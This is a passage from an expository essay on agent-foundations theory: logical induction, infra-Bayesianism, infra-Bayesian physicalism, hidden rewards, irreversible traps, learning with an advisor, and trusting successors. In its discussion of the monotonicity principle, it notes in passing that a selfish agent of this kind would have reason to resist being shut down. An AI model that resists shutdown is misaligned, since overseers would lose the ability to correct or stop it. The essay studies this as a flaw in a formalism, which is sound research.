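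Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction deals with it by setting up an imaginary market in mathematical sentences:

1. Every day, a theorem-prover announces some newly proved statements.
2. The market gives each sentence a price between 0 and $1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders buy and sell according to the prices. Each trader is a program that runs reasonably fast, in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days.
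4. The market chooses prices at which the traders as a group can't make more than a negligible profit, however the open questions turn out.

This guarantees that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian requirement that nobody should ever be able to win money from the agent for certain. Someone who has proved a theorem that the agent hasn't reached yet may well be able to do that.

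The guarantee forces the price of every sentence to converge. If a price kept swinging between 30 and 70 cents, a trader could buy at 30, sell at 70, and collect 40 cents a cycle forever. This rules out the endless oscillation of a Bayesian who updates on one proof after another. The guarantee also constrains the prices of statements of the form "digit *n* of π is a 7", for digits too distant to calculate in time. If a tenth of the digits are 7s and no fast program can find a pattern in them, the price has to approach 10 cents. At 15 cents, a trader who sold a share in each statement would gain 5 cents on average.

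The market can also assign sensible prices to sentences about itself. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price of such sentences were clearly below 50 cents, they would be true and traders would profit by buying them. If it were clearly above, they would be false and traders would profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price approaches 50 cents. Here, too, the right degree of uncertainty avoids the paradox.

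### From theorems to observations

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) used a betting market for forecasting alone, before Appel and Kosoy used one to prove regret bounds. Its gamblers bet on observations instead of sentences, and each imprecise hypothesis has its own gamblers. If a gambler starts with 1/1,024 of all the money and nobody may go into debt, it can multiply its money by at most 1,024. The bound on a Bayesian mixture's loss has the same form, with a hypothesis's prior weight in place of the gambler's starting share.

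Kosoy proved that for any list of imprecise hypotheses, finite or infinite, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true hypothesis on the list. This holds even if the environment chooses its digits after seeing the forecast. For example, suppose the digits come in pairs, where an opponent picks the first digit by reversing the forecaster's guess and the second digit always repeats the first. The forecaster will never learn to predict the first digits, but it will learn to predict the second ones if its list includes the hypothesis that the second digit repeats the first. An ordinary Bayesian learner has no such guarantee. Kosoy told Filan that when part of a sequence behaves in a way the prior doesn't cover, the learner can also fail to learn the regular part.

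This is about as much as one could ask of a forecaster dealing with self-reference. It can't predict an opponent that reverses its guesses, but it can learn any stable facts surrounding the opponent. The theorem gives no learning rate and doesn't account for the computation the forecasts require. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy trace infra-Bayesianism back to this work. They note that logical induction already works without realizability, but that they still needed a version for agents that act.

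### Kosoy's complaints about logical induction

Despite this debt, Kosoy doesn't think logical induction is the theory an agent needs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four shortcomings:

- It concerns only beliefs, so it guarantees nothing about how well an agent achieves its goals.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rates. The theorems also arrive in a fixed order, which makes learning astronomically inefficient, when an agent ought to choose for itself what to compute.
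- It doesn't address the cost of computation. The traders have to be fast, but the market that outwits them is far slower.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

The objections about convergence rates and computing requirements apply equally to Kosoy's 2017 theorem. The objection about goals is more fundamental, because an agent could assign the right probability to every sentence about the digits of π and still never work out the one fact its plans depend on.

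Her alternative is the metacognitive agent. Besides its usual actions and observations, it has an internal channel through which it can run any program and see the output. It treats the results as it treats other observations, learning from them which computations give which answers. Suppose one lever pays 60 cents and another pays a dollar if a certain program prints 1. The agent thinks this has a probability of one half. If it has to choose at once, it takes the 60 cents. If it can run the program first, at a cost of 10 cents in lost time, it expects

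$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.70$$

dollars, so it runs the program. Thinking has become a kind of exploration, and the agent can weigh it against other uses of its time.

This design also changes what is unrealizable. "The world behaves like program *P*" is a short hypothesis, even if *P* would take longer than the age of the universe to run. So if the world is computable, the agent can have a completely accurate hypothesis about physics, and the only truths it can't know are mathematical. No computable hypothesis captures all the truths about what programs do, so the agent's beliefs about computations still have to be imprecise. But while an experiment in the outside world may do lasting harm, running a program seldom does, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most of what it needs to know about computations. It might also discover better ways of forming beliefs about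 them, and so improve its own learning algorithm.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents metacognitive agents as a research direction and gives no regret bound for them. The most solid starting point is an older body of results about finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a manageable number of questions if it can ask what the machine does on a given input and where a proposed description of the machine goes wrong. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. For the second, it can use its current description to make predictions and wait for a mistake. But real computations are much richer than finite automata, and Kosoy notes that the field is notorious for its impossibility results. She told Filan that infra-Bayesianism deals with logical uncertainty "to some extent"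 and that adding the internal channel does better. This is reasonable as a claim to have a suitable framework, but the framework has not yet produced a solution.

### Demski's answer

In a discussion with Kosoy, Demski found it plausible that her agents could handle logical uncertainty, but he thought they left out something more general. People sometimes sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer view, though they can't name anything they learned overnight. Demski wanted a theory in which such changes of mind can be rational without new evidence behind each one. Kosoy replied that there is hidden evidence, which is the results of computations. Demski agreed that the changes can be described this way, but he preferred a theory that sets limits on rational changes of belief and leaves the hidden process unspecified. Logical induction is such a theory, because it accepts any way of setting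 prices that the traders can't exploit.

Kosoy questioned why an agent should care about traders who don't exist. She argued that standards for beliefs should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness of his approach. He defended the approach by saying that asking whether a bookmaker could exploit an agent has repeatedly led to principles that people find attractive for other reasons, but he said he would welcome a link to more practical standards.

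Demski also had a test case, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button, no matter when. Each day it can reason that it will press the button tomorrow, so it never does. Demski sketched an argument that an agent using logical induction would eventually press it. The agent never becomes certain that the button will be pressed later, but it becomes almost certain that pressing it today works, so at some point pressing it today looks better. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem. She was also sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future, and the paradox disappears if the goal values early success even slightly more than late success, since each delay then makes the outcome worse. Demski thought it unwise to rule out unlimited-future goals in advance, because people might turn out to have them.

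Neither Demski nor Kosoy thought that logical induction already does everything infra-Bayesianism does. Demski suspected that a broader theory contains both, perhaps a market with a gap between buying and selling prices. Imprecise hypotheses already produce such a gap. If the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the gap for a bet that pays a dollar on heads runs from 30 to 45 cents. Nobody had worked out the combined theory. Kosoy said that a theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would convince her.

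### Do ideal theories help limited agents?

One critic doubts that any theory in this style can guide an embedded agent. The argument appeared as a comment on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* and in the essay *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* The critic observes that theories of ideal reasoning tend to start with a set *S* of practical strategies and define the ideal as a rule *R* that searches through all of *S* and does what the best strategies recommend. *R* does at least about as well as anything in *S*, but it usually isn't in *S* because the search takes too much computation. For AIXI's prior, *S* contains the computable forecasters and *R* is uncomputable, while for logical induction, *S* contains the fast traders and *R* is slow.

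Any agent someone builds is a single strategy in *S*. If averaging over models is a good idea, a practical agent does its averaging inside that one strategy. The theory describes only the further advantage of a search no practical agent can carry out. The critic also denies that good agents approximate *R*. A chess master's moves may resemble the moves one would get by consulting every possible chess player and weighting their advice by past results, but the master doesn't choose them that way.

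Some commenters defended idealization in general. One said that engineers often start with an ideal method and add assumptions until it becomes practical, then check those assumptions if the result misbehaves. Another pointed to chess programs, which work well by cutting the ideal player's search down to a few moves and then estimating who is winning.

The critic answered that one can approximate the same ideal in many ways, and that knowing the ideal isn't enough to tell which will work. For example, ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … give 3.04, while five terms of the standard series for 6 arcsin(½) give 3.1415. Both series converge to π, so being an approximation to π can't explain why one does so much better. This is a good point, but it shows only that an ideal is not enough. Chess programmers had to find good ways of estimating positions, and they knew what the estimates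 were for because they had the ideal.

Another commenter mentioned reflective oracles, which are an exception to the critic's pattern. *R* belongs to *S* in this case, because an agent with the oracle can carry out the best response to agents with the oracle. The critic hadn't known of these results and called them very relevant, but distinguished theories that apply only to agents as powerful as the theory assumes from theories that apply to agents of any power, however small. The theory of AIXI with a reflective oracle is of the first kind, so it can explain why that agent is well designed but not whether a real robot is.

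Demski and Garrabrant don't need their answers to run on a computer, but they accept that the assumptions that make a model impossible to run can also make it too different from what it is supposed to explain. They think this has happened with AIXI. If the critic's argument is right, it has also happened with logical induction.

Kosoy's programme is better placed to answer the objection, because she wants regret bounds for algorithms that a computer can run in reasonable time. Such a bound is a fact about a member of *S*, and simple bandit algorithms already have one. But Appel and Kosoy's general algorithm isn't efficient, and the metacognitive agent has no bound, so the same objection still applies to her theory in rich environments.

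## The agent's place in the world and values about unseen things

Every hypothesis so far, precise or imprecise, has described what the agent will observe after each of its actions. This causes two problems, even if the hypothesis leaves some observations unspecified. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will judge simplicity from its own position in the world, and its goals can refer only to what it observes.

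### A towel over the camera

The equations of physics describe particles and fields. To predict what a robot's camera will show, one also needs a rule that picks out the camera from everything else in the universe and turns the state of its atoms into pixel values. Another rule has to turn the robot's commands into movements of its motors. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, think these "bridge rules" probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Every realistic hypothesis that AIXI considers has to include bridge rules. Naturalized induction is MIRI's name for the problem of learning about the world without a fixed boundary between agent and environment.

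By the bounded-loss guarantee, a one-kilobyte bridge rule adds at most about 8,000 bits to a forecaster's total log-loss. One could argue from this that the extra length hardly matters, but Kosoy and Appel answer that practical algorithms can need far more experience than this as hypotheses get longer. In the password game, for example, each extra digit doubles the number of attempts.

Kosoy and Appel also object to what an agent like AIXI finds plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of the agent's observations. The agent can therefore add to ordinary physics the rule that the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) doubles once all pixels are black, and the resulting hypothesis is only slightly longer. If the addition takes 20 bits, the new hypothesis has about a millionth of the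 weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent sees before the first blackout counts against it. A physicist would have to describe the camera in terms of particles to state the same exception. If that took 1,000 bits, the exception's relative weight would be 2^(−1,000). Each short exception has little weight, but there are many of them. Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be very unsure what follows any event that is simple to describe from their own viewpoint.

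An infra-Bayesian agent with a simplicity prior has the same problem. It can leave the consequences of a blackout open, but its prior still includes the strange hypothesis, which still has a short description. Imprecision doesn't remove this bias because it doesn't change the language used to express the hypotheses, which is where the bias comes from.

Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining why creatures like it exist. Before it has any data, it considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long. A hypothesis that someone is simulating the agent may need shorter bridge rules than the true hypothesis does, which is one source of malign hypotheses.

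### Caring about what one never sees

AIXI's reward is one of its inputs, so it can't reflect Kosoy's example of malaria among people the agent never hears about. The obvious repair is to replace the value of the world with its expected value given what the agent has observed. If *U*(*w*) is the value of world *w*, and *h* is the agent's history of actions and observations, the new utility is

$$U'(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid h\,]$$

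Under the prior, *U* and *U′* give every policy the same expected value, so this repair loses nothing if one only wants the agent to do well on average. But a regret bound is a guarantee about one particular world, and *U′* mixes several worlds.

Suppose a robot ships mosquito nets every year to either the north or the south of a country. Only one region has malaria, and each is equally likely to be that region. A shipment to the right region prevents 100 cases a year, but the robot never learns the results. *U′* is 50 a year whatever the robot does, so a robot that always ships north has no regret by this measure. If malaria is in the south, its real regret is 100 a year, forever. No algorithm could have avoided this risk, because any policy's losses in the two possible worlds add up to 100 a year, so it must lose at least 50 a year in one of them. The robot can't learn which region has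 malaria, so its zero regret under *U′* is not evidence of learning.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two further objections. Efficient learning requires assumptions about the utility function, and assumptions that are natural for *U* may make little sense for *U′*. Different agents have different observations and no natural shared prior over them. If each agent's goals concern only its own observations, then we can't say that a robot and its owner want the same thing.

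### Physics and programs in one hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses both problems by changing what a hypothesis is about. A physicalist hypothesis has three parts:

- A set of physical states. Each hypothesis has its own set, which might consist of arrangements of particles, quantum fields, or whole histories of the universe.
- A set of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program on a finite list. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which, because it hasn't run all the programs.
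- An imprecise belief about which physical states go with which computational universes. For example, if someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number on the screen matches the output of that computation.

The agent then has to work out which programs the world is running. Kosoy and Appel's answer is that the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. They make this exact with an operation called the bridge transform. It is easiest to state for a hypothesis that simply lists the allowed pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* a physical state. The transform adds a third item, α, which is a set of computational universes that the physical state doesn't distinguish. If *A* is the list of allowed pairs, then

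$$(y, \alpha, x) \text{ is allowed} \iff y \in \alpha \;\text{ and }\; (y', x) \in A \text{ for every } y' \in \alpha$$

The physical state could still be the same if the actual outputs were replaced with those of any other member of α. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the world is running that program.

### A universe with one flag

Imagine a universe that consists of a single flag, which is either up or down. The agent is a program *G*. Its input is the colour of a room, red or green, and its output is "up" or "down". There are four computational universes, because *G* could give either answer to each colour. Now suppose the flag is up:

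| Hypothesis | Computational universes that fit | What the world must be running |
|---|---|---|
| The flag shows *G*'s answer to red | The two where *G* answers "up" to red | *G* with input "red" |
| The flag shows *G*'s answer to green | The two where *G* answers "up" to green | *G* with input "green" |
| The flag is always up | All four | Nothing |
| The flag is up if *G*'s two answers match | The two where they match | Neither answer alone, only whether they match |

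The agent can know its own source code through quining, so it can look for *G* in each hypothesis. Under the first hypothesis, the world runs *G* with the input "red", so the agent should expect to see a red room. It needs no bridge rule to point it to a camera. If it sees a green room instead, it can ignore the first hypothesis, because *G*'s answer to green has no effect on the flag under that hypothesis. It can also ignore the third hypothesis, because nothing it does there makes any difference, as with the unavoidable meteor.

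The connection between program and flag can also be unreliable. Suppose the flag is up with probability 0.9 if *G* answers "up" to red and with probability 0.2 if it answers "down". Considering this one program alone, Kosoy and Appel prove that

$$P(\text{program is not running}) \;\le\; 1 - d(\varphi_{\text{up}}, \varphi_{\text{down}})$$

where φ_up and φ_down are the distributions over physical states for the two answers, and *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here *d* is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the program runs with a probability of at least 70 percent. This is what one would expect from a wire that transmits the answer 70 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the flag to chance, up two times in three.

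To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform to its hypotheses, keeps only the possibilities in which *G* outputs what the policy prescribes, and calculates the highest expected loss that remains. It picks the policy with the lowest such loss. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is a maximum.) The agent's action is now a fact about the world, as it is for Emmy. The agent can still consider alternatives, because it has Knightian uncertainty about the output of its own program.

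Kosoy and Appel make an exception for false memories. Somebody could run *G* on an invented record of the past, and an agent that took responsibility for its answers to such records could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. So a policy has to match *G*'s answer to a record only if the world also ran *G* at every earlier step and *G* chose the actions in the record. They call this definition tentative.

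This approach removes the strange expectations about the towel. A hypothesis now has to describe an exception for black pixels in terms of physical states, which Kosoy and Appel estimate adds about as many bits as the agent's own source code. The approach also favors theories that explain the agent's existence, because a hypothesis has more influence on the agent's choices if the agent probably exists under it.

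The number of copies of the agent makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that this number isn't even well defined. Two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is unclear whether one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two.

Kosoy and Appel also found that when the agent has a clean boundary and the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, each policy gets the same value as in ordinary infra-Bayesianism. The values can differ if a predictor simulates a selfish agent, because the agent then counts the simulated experiences as its own.

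### Goals defined by computations

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, whether or not the agent observes them. Defining loss this way also helps with ontological crises, in which an agent's goals refer to things that don't appear in its best theory of the world. For example, an agent might want paperclips and then learn that the world consists of quantum fields. A rule for translating fields into paperclips would be another bridge rule with the same flaw, because the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles when all paperclips are red would again have a short description.

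Kosoy and Appel define such goals through computations instead. An agent that wants diamonds can take any theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry, and value worlds that run a simulation of that theory with many diamonds in it. A world that contains real diamonds can count as running such a simulation, even if its basic laws are those of quantum fields. They don't yet know how to define a goal this way when the theory involves chance. All physicalist agents have goals about the same things, which makes clear what it means for a robot and its owner to want the same outcome.

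A physicalist agent, however, can't prefer a real thing to a simulation of it, so it values a simulated village without malaria as much as a real one. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that some people will object to this, but said it can also be liberating, since it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation. But someone who donates mosquito nets probably does care whether the village is real, and no theorem shows that they shouldn't.

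### Why more computation can never be worse

The bridge transform can show that the world is running a given program but can never rule it out, because a closer look at the flag, down to its threads, might always reveal further computation. Combined with worst-case reasoning, this restricts the values the agent can have.

Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 if the world runs a simulation of a person in pain and 0 if it doesn't. The simulation might be running whatever the agent does, so the worst case is always 1 and the preference never affects a decision. The only preferences that can affect its decisions are those on which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, it requires

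$$L(\text{neither}) \;\ge\; L(\text{red only}),\; L(\text{green only}) \;\ge\; L(\text{both})$$

where *L* is the loss. A selfish agent of this kind must treat death as the worst possible outcome, which is a reason for it to resist being shut down. It can never object to an extra copy of itself, however miserable the copy would be. For agents that care about others, no world can be worse than no world at all.

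Such an agent can't even want fewer people to have malaria, which is what Kosoy's malaria example seems to call for. It can want the world to run a healthy village. But in the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel construct, the loss depends only on the best history that the world runs, so a second, separate village full of malaria would not increase it.

Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. They found it most plausible that people don't reason as perfect physicalists, so their preferences needn't obey the principle. Other responses were that the formalism is wrong, that people who prefer death to a terrible life don't fully believe death is the end, and that one should accept the principle.

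They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. If an AI adopted a version of its user's goals that obeyed the principle, it would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse. They noted an exception for an AI with several users, which might create a separate world for each and would overlook the harm if Alice's world contained atrocities against Bob.

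Kosoy later called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a repair and credits her with the mathematics. The new version, the conservative bridge transform, starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as little as the hypothesis allows. If the flag shows *G*'s answer to "red", the agent can now conclude that the world isn't running *G* with the input "green". It can therefore prefer that the world not run some program, which monotonicity had ruled out.

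The repair has a drawback. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar one in 2021 and rejected it because they expected it to interfere with learning. Under the original transform, an agent that narrows down its hypothesis never has to consider new possibilities about which programs are running. Ogren shows that under the conservative transform it can have to. Suppose a program's output is either 1 or 2, and the universe has only one possible state. If the agent has no idea which output is correct, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then rules out 2, the transform implies that the program is running, because a hypothesis can fix an output only if the world computes it. The agent therefore has to accept a claim about the world that it had previously excluded, because it learned something about mathematics. It is hard to say how much this matters until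 somebody develops a theory of learning for physicalist agents.

### Hidden rewards

Kosoy has also proposed a more conventional way to give an agent goals about things it doesn't observe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it the hidden-reward approach:

1. Choose an ontology, which is a list of the states the agent cares about, with rules for how they change and what the agent observes in each. The rules can be imprecise, since they needn't describe the whole world.
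2. Describe each possible environment in full, and say which state of the ontology each of its own states corresponds to.
3. Let the reward depend on the state of the ontology instead of the observation.
4. Calculate regret separately in each environment, using this reward.

For the robot with the nets, malaria in the north and malaria in the south remain separate environments. A robot that always ships north has a regret of 0 in the first and 100 a year in the second, which correctly shows that it hasn't learned. So an agent with hidden rewards may be unable to learn even if it can undo every mistake. If the robot could commission a survey, a good algorithm would pay for it once and then ship to the right region every year. For problems without lasting consequences, the theory of partial monitoring already classifies which regret bounds are possible when feedback doesn't reveal the reward.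 Kosoy would like to extend it to problems where actions have later effects.

An ontology can also wrongly limit what the agent expects to observe. Suppose that in the robot's ontology, every village is either infected or healthy, a village's status never changes, and blood tests are always positive in infected villages and negative in healthy ones. If a village's results alternate between positive and negative, none of the robot's hypotheses fits. But the ontology is meant to express what the robot cares about, and the world need not conform to it. Kosoy therefore looks for undogmatic ontologies, which are compatible with every possible pattern of observations.

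This is easy to achieve in useless ways. If test results have no connection with infection, any pattern is possible, but the robot can't learn who is infected. If "infected" just means that the last test was positive, the robot can learn it, but its goal is again about observations. A useful ontology has to be undogmatic and learnable, and its rewards must not reduce to rewards for observations. Kosoy found one by defining each state by what the agent would observe after any future course of action. A goal can then refer to what is behind a door that the agent never opens. She later found a way to construct many more, including some with finitely many states. The agent could still check what is behind the door, though, and it is less clear how to handle goals about things it could never check.

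Hidden rewards don't require the monotonicity principle, but they don't solve the towel problem, because the agent can still judge simplicity from its own viewpoint. Kosoy thinks it may be possible to translate hidden rewards into physicalism, which would let a designer use both.

### An extension or a new foundation?

Hidden rewards are clearly learning theory. They change what the reward depends on and keep the rest. Physicalism is harder to classify.

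Kosoy regards physicalism as a product of infra-Bayesianism. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would do, she answered, "We really need infrabayesianism." The example of the flag that is always up shows why. Take a program that prints 0 or 1 and has no connection with the flag. With Knightian uncertainty about the output, the bridge transform correctly allows that the program may not be running. Suppose instead that the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half. If the program weren't running, one could change every 1 to a 0 without affecting the flag. But 0 would then have a probability of 1, which contradicts the hypothesis, so the transform implies that the program is running. With precise probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time. Kosoy also doesn't see how to get physicalism from any other approach to non-realizability.

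Kosoy told Filan that adopting physicalism is similar to getting a better prior, and that researchers can begin to study self-improvement and games between programs without it. The comparison is close to exact for selfish agents. Kosoy and Appel point out that a selfish physicalist agent behaves like an agent that is outside its world and has an unusual prior, defined partly by the agent's own source code. AIXI can't have such a prior because it has no finite source code, but a metacognitive agent might discover physicalism for itself. If so, the privileged viewpoint is a fault in the prior, and choosing a good prior is a normal task for learning theory.

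But a better prior doesn't explain what it means for a world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel had to supply a definition, and they justify it mostly by its pleasing mathematical properties, not by what it helps an agent learn. Physicalism also treats the agent's choice as a fact about the world, and specifies what would follow if the agent's program gave a different output. Demski and Garrabrant asked for an account of these things.

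So the narrow thesis, that a good theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses would be enough, fails here. Imprecise hypotheses are necessary, but Kosoy and Appel also had to change what hypotheses describe and what goals are defined over, and to add the bridge transform. These changes look more like the new foundations that Demski and Garrabrant wanted, although Kosoy and Appel reached them by studying non-realizability.

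The broad thesis, that the puzzles belong to learning theory as a whole, could still be right, but it needs regret bounds for physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel had none in 2021, and Ogren calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the framework. Kosoy told Filan that it should be possible to prove a simple bound: if an agent can run an experiment, at little loss, that reveals which universe it is in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

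Even that bound would assume that the agent's memory is accurate and its computer works correctly. Emmy's memory is part of her world, where accidents or other agents can alter it. Physicalism removes the boundary between agent and world from the agent's hypotheses, but the conditions under which the agent can learn still require some of that boundary.

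## Irreversible mistakes, successors and hostile subsystems

If an accident wipes Emmy's memory, she loses some reward and her learning ends, so she can never use what the accident taught her. Regret bounds handle such events poorly, even when the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

### Worlds that allow only one mistake

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Her example has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one environment, *a* earns a reward of 1 every round, and *b* sends the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. If the agent's first action is *a* with probability *q*, it expects to lose about (1 − *q*)*T* over *T* rounds in the first environment and about *qT* in the second. These losses add up to *T*, so in at least one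 environment the agent's expected loss is half the available reward or more. Since this holds for every algorithm, no useful regret bound exists.

The agent's hypotheses include the true environment, so non-realizability plays no part here. Imprecise hypotheses don't help. If the agent puts both environments in one credal set and can't randomize, each action has a worst-case value of 0. Its regret under that hypothesis is then zero whatever it does, but only because no action guarantees more than 0.

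Whether a world contains a trap also depends on whether a theorist treats the uncertainty as being about which environment the agent is in or as randomness within a single environment. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which action is fatal. There is then only one environment, the best policy earns half the reward on average, and both actions have zero regret, even though the agent is just as likely to be ruined as when it was unsure which environment it was in.

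Most learning theorists rule traps out by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that the world resets at intervals. Some compare the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this standard counts an agent stuck in a permanently bad state as successful, because no agent could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

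An agent could instead ignore regret and do whatever looks best under its prior. If it thinks the first environment is nine times as likely as the second, it takes *a*, and few people would call that foolish. But in larger problems the best plan is hard to find. Without traps, an efficient algorithm can get close to the best plan in worlds with few states, because it can act on a guess and correct it later. With traps, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard for a small number of simple, deterministic hypotheses, so a fast general method exists only if P = NP. The problem is hard partly because the agent has to plan for every set of hypotheses that its observations might not rule out, and 20 hypotheses have about a million subsets. It remains open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee some fixed fraction of the best plan's value.

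Other agents make traps common, because they remember. Someone who catches a robot lying may never trust it again.

Damage to oneself fits the same definition. A robot that drives off a cliff, or overwrites its code with a faulty version, can no longer act as it would have. Kosoy suggests valuing such a state by what would happen in the world without the agent. But the agent can't learn from its own experience which states these are, because it can't recover from the first one it enters. Emmy's ability to break herself is therefore a problem for learning theory, as Kosoy holds, but the problem isn't caused by her hypotheses being too simple.

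### Learning without trying everything

One of Kosoy's proposals, the expanding safety envelope, starts from actions that the designer knows to be safe. While taking only these, the agent may discover other safe actions, which may in turn reveal more. For example, a warehouse robot that knows only that the floor is safe could watch loaded carts cross a ramp, and then use the ramp itself. A theorist would compare the robot with the best policy that uses only actions it could discover in this way. With a rich prior, though, an agent can rarely be certain that a new action is safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects optimality guarantees to be computationally infeasible for agents that sometimes take risks.

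Researchers have proved theorems about agents that can ask for help. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any move to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed an earlier version's requirement that the best action be the advisor's most likely choice.

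Each hypothesis now describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour in it. In the example with two environments, the agent delegates its first move. If the advisor takes *a*, the agent must be in the first environment, because in the second the advisor would never do that. A single request for help is enough. The general algorithm is:

1. Start with equal belief in each of *N* hypotheses, and divide time into intervals.
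2. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and adopt the policy that would be best if it were true.
3. Before each move, check the planned action against every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, delegate.
4. Update on what happens, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

For an agent that looks about *H* rounds ahead, regret is at most of order *H*^(3/4), and the number of delegations is very likely to be at most of order *H*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million rounds loses at most a million units of reward, or a hundredth of a unit per round, and very likely asks for help at most 100 times. The constants can be large, because both bounds grow roughly as *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. For a hundred hypotheses, that factor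 is about 1,000.

The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. In a bandit where every lever is safe, someone who pulls levers at random qualifies as an advisor, and the agent still learns to pull the best one. But the theorem covers only environments on the agent's finite list, each with finitely many states and actions. It deals with traps by assuming realizability, while Emmy has to deal with them without that assumption.

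Plaut and colleagues need no list of environments and allow infinitely many states, since a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is planning. They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Because one catastrophe can cost all later reward, the agent's total risk over its whole life has to shrink towards zero as that life gets longer. Over *T* rounds, the regret and the number of questions are both at most of order

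$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. An agent that asks half a million questions in a million rounds is hardly independent. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. And because Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, an agent with a mediocre mentor may remain mediocre, whereas Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor.

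An advisor may stop acting sensibly as the agent changes the world around them. A critic of Kosoy's proposal imagined an AI that is building a nuclear reactor and hands the controls to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy replied that the advisor and the agent could both keep a diary of their reasoning. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without a written explanation of how it works, so an agent that learns from the advisor wouldn't either. She had not formally analyzed this idea at the time.

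Advice may also just shift the difficulty to the advisor. Children have parents to keep them out of traps, but humanity as a whole had no advisor. Kosoy's tentative explanation is that people live in a fairly favourable world, where a small group can rarely ruin things for everyone. She added that this is not encouraging when it comes to the risks of AI.

Kosoy's metacognitive agent is meant to help with the planning problem, because it can run programs to find out which computations improve its plans. But it cannot compute which of two untested actions is fatal if it knows nothing relevant. Kosoy has solved the problem of traps for an agent with a sane advisor and a short list of possible worlds, but has only proposals for other cases.

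### Trusting a successor

An agent may also improve itself on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and remaining the same agent over time, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its world. They want an agent to be able to trust its future self without predicting exactly what it will do, much as a traveller can plan a route to a new city without planning every step. Bayesian theory can't describe this kind of trust, because an ideal Bayesian that knew its successor was rational could already work out everything the successor would do.

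Logic has an obstacle of its own. Imagine an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe, and that wants to hand over to a faster machine with the same rule and the same logic. It can't check the machine's future proofs one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the machine proves is true. It must therefore be able to prove, for every statement *P*,

$$\Box P \rightarrow P$$

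Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, implies that the agent can prove this only for statements it can prove directly, so it has to prove each of the successor's conclusions itself before trusting them. If the agent instead adds the guarantee as an axiom covering everything the enlarged logic can prove, Löb's theorem yields a proof of every statement, including 0 = 1. An agent can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker logic than its own, but then each generation has to reason with a weaker logic than the one before.

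Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its future self without reason avoids it, but can fall into the procrastination paradox. When they wrote, researchers had shown how to avoid both problems only for limited agents, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

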